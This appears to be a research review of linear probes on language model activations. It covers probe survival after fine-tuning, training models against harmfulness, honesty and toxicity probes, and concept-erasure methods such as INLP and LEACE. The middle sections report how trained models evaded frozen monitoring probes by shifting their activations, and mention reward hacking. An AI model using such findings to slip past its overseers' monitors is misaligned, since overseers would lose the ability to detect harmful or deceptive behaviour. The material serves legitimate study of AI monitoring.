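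Reinforcement learning doesn't always affect probes this much. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained from the same four base models using only reinforcement learning. The average cosine between activations for the same prompt before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distillation, and the fixed probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos excluded these models from the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

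### Restoring a probe without labels

Fixed probes declined most steeply in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three models tested. These appear to be the paper's small synthetic models, with activations of 256 numbers, which learned to predict short stories built from a template.

The paper restored the probes with an affine map, which multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. To fit one, a researcher runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled inputs and chooses the matrix A and vector c that bring Ax′ + c as close as possible to x, where x′ is the new activation and x the old one. The fixed probe then scores the mapped activation:

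w·(Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new model, with weight vector Aᵀw. Realignment therefore produces a new direction, as retraining does, but finds it by matching the old activations, without using the property's labels.

This makes a successful realignment more informative than a successful retraining. A retrained probe may have found any feature that predicts the labels, including one that further training created. A realigned probe works because some direction in the new model approximately reproduces the old probe's scores on each input. That suggests further training moved a representation the model already had, but doesn't prove it, because the map can also reproduce the old scores from other features that correlate with them.

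About 7,000 pairs of activations were enough to restore the probes in all nine cases, but only three of them seem to involve further training. In the other six, the probe was moved between models trained from different random starting points, where there is no reason to expect the coordinates to match. The finding that rotation recovers about half of the loss comes from three cases, only one of which involved further training. In the same three cases, maps confined to one or four dimensions recovered almost nothing, so the activations had changed in many directions.

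Duan found that realignment also works in full-sized language models. In 111 of the 216 comparisons in a repair test, the probe's performance had declined enough to need repair, and an affine map fitted on separate, unlabelled prompts repaired it every time. The criterion was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring the probe above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Personal-information probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, as did random rotations.

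Another approach is to describe activations in a way that rotation doesn't change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and run them through each model. They replace each new activation with its angles to the anchors' activations, and train the probe on those angles. If an update rotates every activation around the origin in the same way, the angles stay the same, and so do the probe's scores. Stretching or translating the activations generally changes the angles.

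A repeat of Duan's test used XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on refusals with LoRA and QLoRA. Probes that used angles computed over all layers together kept their performance better than ordinary fixed probes. They also did better than single-layer angle-based probes, which are equally immune to rotation. Part of the advantage must therefore come from combining layers, so the result doesn't show that rotation was the main cause of the ordinary probes' decline.

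### Angles measured across training stages

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages, and some publish a checkpoint after each. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared four Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after training on preferences between answers, and the final reasoning model. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each checkpoint, they averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a direction for evaluation awareness.

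The directions from the three later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (angles below 4°). Their cosine with the base model's direction was much lower, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model (angles of about 44° and 34°), so nearly all of the change in direction happened during supervised fine-tuning.

By the cosine rule, a probe fixed on the base model would keep about 72% or 83% of the separation in the later models, and one fixed after supervised fine-tuning would keep almost all of it. But these cosines compare directions, not a fixed probe's scores, and Tsatsos's results show that the two can be only loosely related. All four stages also used the same 16 pairs, so the directions share any errors from the choice of prompts.

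The cosine between two directions also depends on how the activation coordinates are scaled. Heidari and colleagues computed their directions without rescaling the activations. When Tsatsos did the same for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine between its direction and the base model's ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave a steady cosine of 0.82.

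Supervised fine-tuning also made evaluation prompts easier to tell apart from ordinary ones in both Olmo 3 models. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar change in the older OLMo-2-7B, where the accuracy of refitted probes rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at this stage and then levelled off. A probe trained on the base model and left unchanged could keep its old accuracy through fine-tuning and still be much less accurate than a retrained one.

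### Retrained probes in research on forgetting

The comparison of fixed and retrained probes has a precedent in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks often do badly on earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If each task has its own output layer, the old task's layer acts as a fixed probe on a network that has since changed. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) instead retrained a linear classifier on the old task, and found that networks trained with no protection against forgetting often lost little by this measure. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess et al., 2023) argued that the loss looks small only in absolute terms. If a retrained classifier scores 60% before the network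 learns a task, 70% afterwards and 62% once the network has learned other tasks, it has lost only 8 points, but these are 8 of the 10 that learning the task had added. The paper found that, relative to what the network had gained, forgetting in the representation tended to be as severe as forgetting in the output. The same objection applies to a retrained probe that recovers most of a fixed probe's loss, if a probe trained before the model learned the property could have scored nearly as well.

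### What decides whether a fixed probe survives?

The best-supported condition for a fixed probe to work on another model is that the two models share an origin. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same activation size and number of layers but were trained independently, and the probes performed at chance. Probes based on angles to anchors transferred well, so the information was organised similarly in both models but in different coordinates. A fine-tuned model starts with its predecessor's coordinates, and a fixed probe works as long as training leaves them mostly in place.

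The property being probed also matters, since Duan's four kinds of probe fared very differently under the same updates. The reason has not been established, but Duan suggests that a narrow feature, such as the presence of specific personal details, may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can displace more easily. This is geometrically plausible. If two classes differ by only 0.1 along a direction, an update that shifts individual activations by 0.1 in either direction along it, regardless of class, adds as much noise as there is signal. The same shifts would hardly affect a probe whose classes differ by 3.

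Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. Predictions from basic facts, such as the model, property, layer and type of update, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual changes in AUROC. Adding the probe's earlier performance and measurements of the old activations raised this only to 0.70, so the old model's geometry, at least as Duan measured it, added little to the predictions.

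The stage of training may matter too. The probes that fell to chance within 1,500 steps seem to have been trained on small networks that were still learning their task from scratch, whereas those that still worked after distillation came from large models that had finished their main training. A network's coordinates might change more easily early in training, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

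## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed probe?

Ordinary fine-tuning damages a probe only as a side effect, because the probe's score plays no part in the training. Researchers have also made the score part of the training objective, for example by penalising a model whenever a probe for harmful content fires. The old probe should fire less often after such training. This may be because the model has stopped writing harmful content, which is the aim. The model may also still write it without triggering the probe, because the activations have shifted, the classes now differ along another direction, or the layer no longer separates them. If a model ever learns a new direction that an old probe can't detect, it should happen under this kind of training, which rewards a low score on the old probe.

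### Using a probe's score as a loss

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used three models. Two of them comply with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. The third, Qwen3-14B, is a reasoning model that often contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to. Training was meant to make the first two less harmful and the third more honest, with probe scores as the only signal about harm or honesty.

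For harmfulness, the researchers trained a probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses from a public dataset, giving each token the label of its whole response. A score above zero means harmful. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model wrote responses to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the researchers computed

probe loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + w·x + b)

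A token adds nothing to this loss once its score is −1 or lower. The gradient passes through the score into a LoRA adapter, so training can change the activations directly. A second term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to the original model's.

The researchers kept some probes frozen. After every update to the model, they trained some of the others further (continuously updated) and fitted the rest again from scratch (retrained). They did both with the same 1,500 labelled responses as the original fit, run through the current model, so changes in what the model writes can't explain changes in the probes' weights.

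The researchers also tried other detectors, including a set of 16 non-linear probes at the same layer that flags a token if any of them fires. Another language model graded the harmfulness of responses to 40 held-out prompts from 0 to 1, and the table gives the averages. Each figure after training comes from the checkpoint that was least harmful on a separate set of prompts, among those that kept at least 95% of the model's performance on general benchmarks.

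| Model and detector | Before | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero during training, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 in every run. Updating the probes greatly reduced harmfulness, though the low scores don't always reflect good answers. The models almost never refused outright. Instead, they often wrote broken text, especially Mistral, or changed the subject, as when Llama answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The improvement was also fragile, since fine-tuning one of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83.

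The honesty experiment used MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its stated beliefs. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with continuously updated linear probes and to 0.70 with the non-linear ones, and its responses stayed coherent.

### Did the activations shift or turn?

Very different changes inside the model can bring the probe loss to zero. Suppose a probe's scores average 1 on harmful text and −1 on harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each class. Its AUROC is then 0.88, about what linear probes achieved on the two original models. If training subtracts 5 from every score, harmful text averages −4 and harmless text −6. More than 99% of the harmful scores are now below −1, so the loss is almost zero, but AUROC is still 0.88 and a threshold of −5 works as well as 0 did before. If both classes average −4 instead, the loss is also almost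 zero, but AUROC is 0.50 and no threshold separates the classes.

The plots in the paper's appendix look more like the first outcome. In the frozen runs, the average scores of harmful and harmless responses fell together. A two-dimensional projection of Llama's activations over the first five steps shows both classes moving along −w as one cloud and staying separable. The paper concludes that the model evaded the frozen probe by translating its activations, without restructuring the concept. The form of the loss might suggest the second outcome instead, because harmless tokens that already score below −1 add nothing to it. It therefore pushes mainly on harmful tokens, which should bring the classes together along w. Perhaps a common shift is easier to learn because the adapter acts on every token, but the experiments did not test this.

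The plots suggest that a new threshold would have recovered much of the frozen probe's performance, but the paper doesn't report the probe's AUROC after training. The projection doesn't settle this, because its second axis is not w, and two classes can stay separable in a plane while moving closer together along one of its axes. Measuring the frozen probe's AUROC on the trained models would answer the question without any retraining.

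On the two models trained against a frozen linear probe, new linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. The trained models therefore still contained the information the probes detect. If the old probe's AUROC was also still near 0.88, there was no AUROC gap between the fixed and retrained probes, and the old probe failed only because of its threshold.

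Moving the threshold with the activations might also have improved the training. If the researchers had reset b after every step to keep the average score of benign text the same, a common shift would no longer have lowered the loss. Their updated and retrained probes could change both b and w, so we can't tell from the results how much of the fall in harmfulness depended on the new direction. The researchers say only that refitting the probe at all matters most. A run that refitted b alone would separate the effect of changing b from that of changing w.

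### What does a turn of 90° add?

The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° from the original weight vector, but this happened in models trained against probes that kept changing. The common shift occurred in different models, which were trained against a frozen probe. The turn therefore does not show that the frozen probe failed because the harm direction had rotated.

The difference may arise because refitting b cancels a common shift, so the loss can fall only through some other change. One such change brings harmful and harmless activations closer together along the current w. That direction then separates them less well, so the next probe gives more weight to other directions. Over 50 steps, this could rotate the probe a long way. The rotation would then come partly from the method, and it need not occur when a developer trains against one frozen probe.

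The angle is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on the same unchanged model, each on a different sample of 500 responses. The cosine between pairs of weight vectors averaged 0.25, an angle of about 75°, which makes a turn of up to 90° look much less striking. The comparison is not exact, because the harmfulness researchers refitted their probes on the same responses each time, so the old and new probes shared most of their sampling errors. But each continuously updated linear probe also received 2,000 more training steps after every update to the model, or 100,000 over a full run, compared with 5,000 in the original fit. That much extra training could turn the weights even if the model did not change. Giving a probe the same extra training on the unchanged model would measure this effect.

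Large angles between old and new probes also appear when nobody trains against a probe. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compares a vision network before and after fine-tuning to recognise individual animals. The cosine between the old and new probes for an animal's sex fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last, though probes predicted sex about as well before fine-tuning as after. The paper notes that fine-tuning may transform the activation space while preserving the concept, so a low cosine doesn't by itself show a functional change. It therefore also tests each network's probes on the other network.

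The harmfulness researchers could likewise apply their turned probes to the original Llama, to see whether the new direction was already readable there.

### Can the model change what the probe reads?

A model's probe score can fall because the model writes different text or because it produces different activations for the same text. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects mathematically in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. If a developer rewards low scores in reinforcement learning without passing a gradient through the score, training makes low-scoring responses more likely and changes the activations for any given response only as a by-product. If the gradient does pass through the score, training also directly changes those activations to lower it.

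In experiments at Goodfire, an interpretability company, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. When gradients did pass through the score in an experiment on reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task), the original probe became substantially worse, even though the model hacked less. A refitted linear probe could still detect the hacking.

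In the harmfulness setting described above, Fel and colleagues also ran the responses through a frozen copy of the original model and used a fixed mean-difference direction in that copy's activations to compute the reward. At the same level of general ability, this method made the trained model less harmful than continuously updated probes did, and it preserved monitoring better.

So a probe can be a useful training signal even if its direction stays fixed. In the earlier experiments, training could change the activations that the frozen probe read. Here the probe read the activations of a copy of the model that training didn't change, so only a change in the text could lower its score. The remaining risk is that the model learns to use harmful wording that the probe doesn't flag.

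### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B with and without a gradient through the probe. In preference training, which used no such gradient, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe, or a text classifier in the control condition, picked the least and most toxic responses, and the model learned to prefer the least toxic one.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic comments, and the loss included the probe's estimated probability of toxicity as a penalty. The gradient passed through the probe, and the text was fixed, so the model could reduce the penalty only by changing its activations.

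About 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic before training. The table shows the results after training, including the AUROC for each kind of probe. The last column is the retrained probes' AUROC minus that of the held-out fixed probes, which were not used to train the model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
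| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 | −0.096 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | −0.012 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | −0.002 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | +0.001 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | +0.026 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | +0.014 |

The retrained probes have a clear advantage only in the last two rows, where the gradient passed through the probes. This fits what Fel and colleagues found. In the run with one probe, AUROC also fell most for the probe that supplied the penalty. It was 0.032 lower than after fine-tuning without a penalty, while AUROC for the held-out probes was 0.010 lower. We would expect this if the penalty mostly affected one direction and the held-out probes read others.

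These differences are small, however, and each row comes from a single training run. If AUROC was measured on 100 responses, like the toxicity rates, a value of 0.95 with 35 toxic responses would have a standard error of about 0.03. Training with a few more random seeds could easily change the pattern.

In the first row, the retrained probes scored almost 0.1 lower than the held-out ones. Lost information can't explain this by itself, since retraining could have recovered the old weights.

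A shortage of toxic examples might explain the difference, though Wehner and Fritz did not test this. If they retrained on 500 responses, as they had for the original probes, about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 before training. But the other two preference-trained models would have had only about 70 and 75 toxic responses, and their retrained probes reached 0.926 and 0.992. A drop from 70 to 55 seems too small to explain the whole difference. A small test set could explain more of it, since an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08 with 11 toxic responses among 100.

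The labels may also have become less reliable. The text classifier that picked the preferred responses also supplied the toxicity labels for training and testing the probes. After the model was trained on those preferences, most of its responses still labelled toxic may have been borderline cases. The new probes would then have been trained on less clear examples than the old ones. Retraining a probe on the original model with only 55 toxic responses would show how much of the deficit the shortage of toxic examples can explain.

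### Does a retrained probe restore oversight?

Some critics object to any training on model internals, because a probe that has shaped a model can no longer serve as an independent check on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 post. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as the view that developers should never train on interpretability signals, and offers its results as evidence against that view. Its position matches that of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who argued in 2026 for more experiments on the benefits and risks of such training. Much of the disagreement depends on whether an auditor can train a new probe afterwards.

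In these experiments, an auditor could mostly recover the concepts by training new linear probes. On the selected checkpoints from the continuously updated runs, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the original models' 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99. Fel and colleagues also recovered the concept with refitted linear probes in most settings, including sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

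However, all six models trained against the 16 non-linear probes lost 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, while the six trained against a single linear probe changed by at most 0.01. These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they can hide losses in other layers. Some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch after every step.

Training against a succession of new probes deserves the most suspicion, because it puts pressure on whichever direction a new probe would find, including the one an auditor's probe would find. Training against a frozen probe puts pressure on only one direction and leaves the others for an auditor to find later. Fifty steps of training against new probes did little damage, but the paper doesn't establish what stronger optimisation would do.

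Retraining also can't restore a monitor that never worked well. Linear probes trained on one dataset of lies were weak on MASK, the benchmark that showed the improvement in honesty. Their AUROC was only 0.73 with the original Qwen3-14B, and 0.72 and 0.69 after the model was trained against the linear and non-linear probes, respectively.

A new probe may not be detecting harmfulness, either. In one example, a trained model turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper presents this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the recipe is harmless, so the probe may just be responding to an alarming word, as the probes that Wang and colleagues tested often did.

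Finally, retraining requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Toxicity is convenient because a text classifier can supply the labels, but deception may leave no trace in the text. A new probe can also fail on a model deliberately trained to avoid monitors if the probe's training data lack the relevant cases. The concept may also survive only in a non-linear form. Fel and colleagues describe this as one of three ways a concept can escape a linear probe; the other two are drifting to another direction and disappearing from the layer. They therefore propose five levels of monitoring to distinguish these cases.

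## If a new probe works after the old direction is removed, is there a second direction?

Researchers also retrain probes on a single model after removing the direction that the old probe uses. If the new probe succeeds, that doesn't show that the model represents the property twice, because removing a probe's weight vector usually leaves part of the difference between the classes in place.

### Iterative nullspace projection

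Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this idea into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They wanted to remove information such as gender from representations of text, so that a later classifier couldn't use it. For a property with two values, one round goes as follows:

1. Train a linear probe and divide its weight vector by its length, which gives a unit vector ŵ.
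2. Remove the component along ŵ by replacing each activation x with x − (x·ŵ)ŵ. (The vectors with no component along ŵ form the probe's nullspace.)
3. Train a new probe on these activations. If it does better than always guessing the most common class, start another round with its weight vector.

In one experiment, a linear classifier separated the 7,500 most male-associated words in a set of word embeddings from the 7,500 most female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removing the classifier's direction and training a new classifier, accuracy was 49.3%. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on representations of short biographies from BERT, an older language model. They write that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace, but the number of rounds is not necessarily the number of directions that encode gender.

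The procedure makes the directions orthogonal. Each round removes the activations' component along ŵ, so putting weight on ŵ can't improve the next probe. Orthogonality is therefore no evidence about the model, and the case for many directions depends on the number of rounds.

### Two successful probes from one difference

The earlier example of correlated noise shows why the number of rounds is misleading. In that example, the class means differ by Δ = (3, 0), and the covariance within each class is Σ = I + 16uuᵀ, with u = (1, 1)/√2. The best probe has the weight vector (9, −8), which is about 42° from Δ, and its AUROC is 0.94.

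Removing (9, −8) leaves every activation on the line through (8, 9). Along this line, the class means are still 24/√145 = 1.99 apart, two thirds of the original distance, and the standard deviation within each class is √(2457/145) = 4.12. The means are therefore 0.48 standard deviations apart, so a second probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63. INLP needs another round and counts two directions, although the class means differ along only one.

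If we remove Δ instead, only the second unit is left, and its AUROC is 0.50. The fixed probe in that example had the weight vector (1, 0), which is parallel to Δ. Removing the direction of this weaker probe (AUROC 0.76) therefore erases the difference completely, while removing the stronger probe's direction doesn't.

Removing ŵ leaves a difference of length |Δ| sin θ, where θ is the angle between ŵ and Δ. The typical angles in Mehrafarin and Konstas's two models are about 73° and 77°, so removing ŵ would leave about 95% and 97% of the difference.

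For Gaussian classes and unlimited data, the number of rounds INLP needs depends on the covariance matrix Σ and the difference between the class means, Δ. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes along which the noise is uncorrelated. In the example these are u, with a variance of 17, and (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 1. The weight vectors from k rounds span the same space as Σ⁻¹Δ, Σ⁻²Δ and so on up to Σ⁻ᵏΔ, and INLP stops when this space contains Δ. That takes as many rounds as there are different variances among the axes on which Δ has a component. A single difference spread over 100 axes with 100 different variances would take 100 rounds to remove, so the number of rounds depends on the noise at least as much as on the property.

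Whether a researcher finds a second direction also depends on the size of the test set, because later probes are often only slightly better than chance. With 20 test prompts in each class, an AUROC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a researcher might reasonably stop after one round. With 1,000 in each class, the standard error is about 0.01, and the researcher would continue.

### When does every linear probe fail?

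Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that all the class means are equal if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as logistic loss.

If the classes have equal mean activations, some constant prediction does at least as well as any linear probe under a convex loss. Replacing each activation with the mean of its class can't increase a probe's expected loss, because a convex loss at the average score is never higher than the average of the losses at the individual scores. When the means are equal, this replacement gives every example the same score, as a constant prediction would.

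For the other half of the proof, suppose that the two class means differ, and let Δ be the positive mean minus the negative mean. At the best constant prediction, where all weights are zero, the gradient of the expected logistic loss with respect to the weights is −π(1 − π)Δ, where π is the share of positive examples. This isn't zero, so moving the weights slightly towards Δ gives a probe with a lower loss than the constant prediction.

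For a property with two values, it is therefore always enough to remove one dimension. The simplest way is to project out Δ. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the means equal, but changes the activations as little as possible on average. With two classes, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − Δ × w·(x − x̄) / (w·Δ)

where w is the best weight vector Σ⁻¹Δ and x̄ is the mean of all activations. LEACE uses the best probe's score to decide how much to subtract, but subtracts it along Δ. In the two-unit example, it leaves the second unit alone and replaces the first with 8/9 of the second, plus a constant. Setting the first unit to a constant would also make the means equal, but would discard the noise that the two units share, which might carry other useful information.

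He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when both classes have the same mean. For example, if every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the other 10% score −9, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.90. Ordinary logistic regression on this score would still set its weight to zero, because the rare large errors would add more to the loss than the frequent small gains would remove. Nonlinear probes can also succeed. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

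### One projection instead of many

A year before the theorem, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested removing the mean difference instead of a classifier's weight vector. It repeated the gender experiments from *Null It Out* and found that one projection worked as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. In the experiment with male, female and neutral words, which requires removing two mean differences, a linear classifier was 34.1% accurate after the removal, compared with 34.9% after INLP and about 33% for guessing.

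The type of classifier also matters. INLP often uses a support vector machine, which places its boundary according to the points near the edges of the two classes. Most points lie further inside and have little or no influence on the weight vector, though they affect the class means. The weight vector can therefore be misaligned with Δ even without correlated noise.

INLP raised the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Removing the mean difference alone didn't produce this improvement, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues matched it by removing the mean difference and then projecting along random directions. This suggests that much of what INLP's later rounds removed had nothing particular to do with gender.

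*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which searches directly for the most damaging projection, also found that removing one dimension was enough for gender. The contrast is even larger for parts of speech. With 18 tags in BERT, INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds and a linear classifier still did better than guessing, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

The training method also explains part of the count of 300 for the biographies. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession, so that gender would be hard to read within professions as well as overall. This goal is more demanding, but with 28 professions and two genders there are only 28 mean differences to remove.

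### Erasing on one sample and probing on another

The theorem applies to the examples used to compute the means, and on those examples erasure is exact. By Cover's result, a flat boundary can separate 500 typical points in 4,096 dimensions however they are labelled. Once we remove the difference between the two class means, no flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, because both have the same centre. But a new sample of 500 has slightly different class means, and removing the old difference doesn't make them equal.

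Suppose again that |Δ| = 3 and that the noise has variance 1 in each of d dimensions. A researcher estimates Δ from n examples per class and projects out the estimate. The part of the true difference that survives has a squared length of about

|Δ|² × (2d/n) / (|Δ|² + 2d/n)

This stays at roughly 2d/n once the true difference is large compared with the estimation error. He and colleagues derive the same dependence on d/n for LEACE. The table shows the best possible probe's AUROC on new data after the projection, which was 0.98 before it.

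| Examples per class used for erasure | AUROC left, d = 4,096 | AUROC left, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

With 250 examples per class and noise in all 4,096 dimensions, erasure removes almost nothing that matters in practice. A researcher who then trained a good probe on plenty of new data might report a second direction, even though the probe was using the original one.

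Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measured this using separate datasets to fit the erasure, train the new probe and test it. After LEACE, almost no gender information could be recovered from BERT, but some information could still be recovered from the speech model HuBERT on unseen data. If estimation error explains the remaining information, the amount should shrink as the sample used to fit the erasure grows. When there are two classes and all three datasets come from the same distribution, the theorem implies that there is no other difference in means for a new linear probe to find.

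Naowarat and colleagues also found that a classifier did as well using only the LEACE subspace for gender, or only the subspace spanned by logistic-regression weights, as it did using BERT's full activation. Since the subspaces differed, they suggest that the representation may be redundant, but redundancy isn't needed to explain this result. For two Gaussian classes, LEACE's projection keeps only one number about each input, w·x, and the logistic-regression subspace keeps the same number. Redundancy also isn't needed to explain why gender remained readable after they removed the logistic-regression weights, because the worked example gives that result with a single difference.

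### What would support several directions?

A property with more than two values can need several directions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes in its study of arithmetic that the means for V values, measured from their overall mean, span at most V − 1 dimensions. The means for ten digits could therefore span nine dimensions, or only one if they lay in order along a line, so the researcher has to examine the means.

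A two-valued property can also need several directions if it changes the activations differently in different kinds of input. Suppose truth adds (2, 1) to the mean activation for affirmative statements and (2, −1) for negated ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall mean difference is (2, 0). After this direction is removed, no linear probe can detect truth in the mixed data, but the second coordinate still differs by 1 among affirmative statements and −1 among negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use this difference, but it will label true negated statements false and false ones true. Truth has two directions in this example, and comparing the mean differences for the two kinds of statement reveals both without repeated retraining.

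This comparison has to use mean differences, because weight vectors can differ even when the difference between class means is the same. Suppose that difference is Δ = (3, 0) in two tasks, but the extra noise lies along (1, 1) in one and (1, −1) in the other. The best weight vectors are then (9, −8) and (9, 8), which are 83° apart. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.94 on its own task and 0.65 on the other.

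He and colleagues tried to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube from a network's representations of chest X-rays. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE made the overall means for images with and without tubes equal, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. This needn't mean that the network had two directions for tubes. The overall difference between images with and without tubes also includes much of the difference between diagnoses, so it points in a different direction from the difference the tube itself makes. To look for two directions, a researcher should compare the differences within each diagnosis with one another, not with the overall difference.

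Finally, two directions might have separate effects when a researcher changes activations along them. Finding that both have some effect doesn't show this, because if the next layer depends only on the sum of two units, adding to either unit changes the output even though the layer uses a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore require that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected, and report several refusal directions that meet this condition.

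### Claims about harmfulness and truth

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for many kinds of harmful content. At all but one of the model's layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the probes' weight vectors. The paper then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes. One direction accounted for at least 84% of the squared length of the new probes' weight vectors, and the paper describes these probes as forming approximately one further direction, orthogonal to the first.

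The orthogonality again comes from the procedure. The agreement among the new probes is more interesting, but a single harmfulness direction could produce it. If all the original probes tilt away from the mean difference to avoid the same noise, removing their directions leaves the same part of that difference each time. Removing the mean differences instead, and testing on separate data, would show whether there is a second direction.

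The evidence for more than one direction is better for truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a two-dimensional truth subspace, with one direction related to whether a statement is affirmative or negated, as in the example above. The second direction may weaken in more capable models, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that their truth direction for affirmative statements was more consistent with the general one. Similarly, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that, among small models, a full linear probe had a larger advantage over a single truth axis in models that knew fewer of the facts. But a full probe can also gain an advantage by cancelling noise, so the size of this gap isn't a measure of how many truth directions there are.

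Azizian and colleagues make the broader claim that truth occupies orthogonal subspaces in different tasks. Most pairs of their probes had cosines below 0.5, and probes with more similar weights transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. But two tasks with the same class difference and different noise can also produce low cosines and poor transfer. Their results are therefore compatible with separate truth directions but don't establish them.

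Ying and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. They first applied INLP to all their truth datasets together and extracted five orthogonal directions. The first direction classified each dataset with an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00, and the later ones also did well. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP isn't an ideal erasure method, but say they chose it because it provides several accurate, orthogonal directions. However, INLP would also provide several such directions if the data contained only a single mean difference in uneven noise, so these results don't show that the model has five general truth directions.

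Next, they removed the directions shared by all or some of the datasets and trained new probes on what was left in each. These probes were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others. A single shared difference would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, although differences in noise might contribute to it. The remaining directions may also reflect how a particular dataset worded its true and false statements, since a language model wrote most of the statements.

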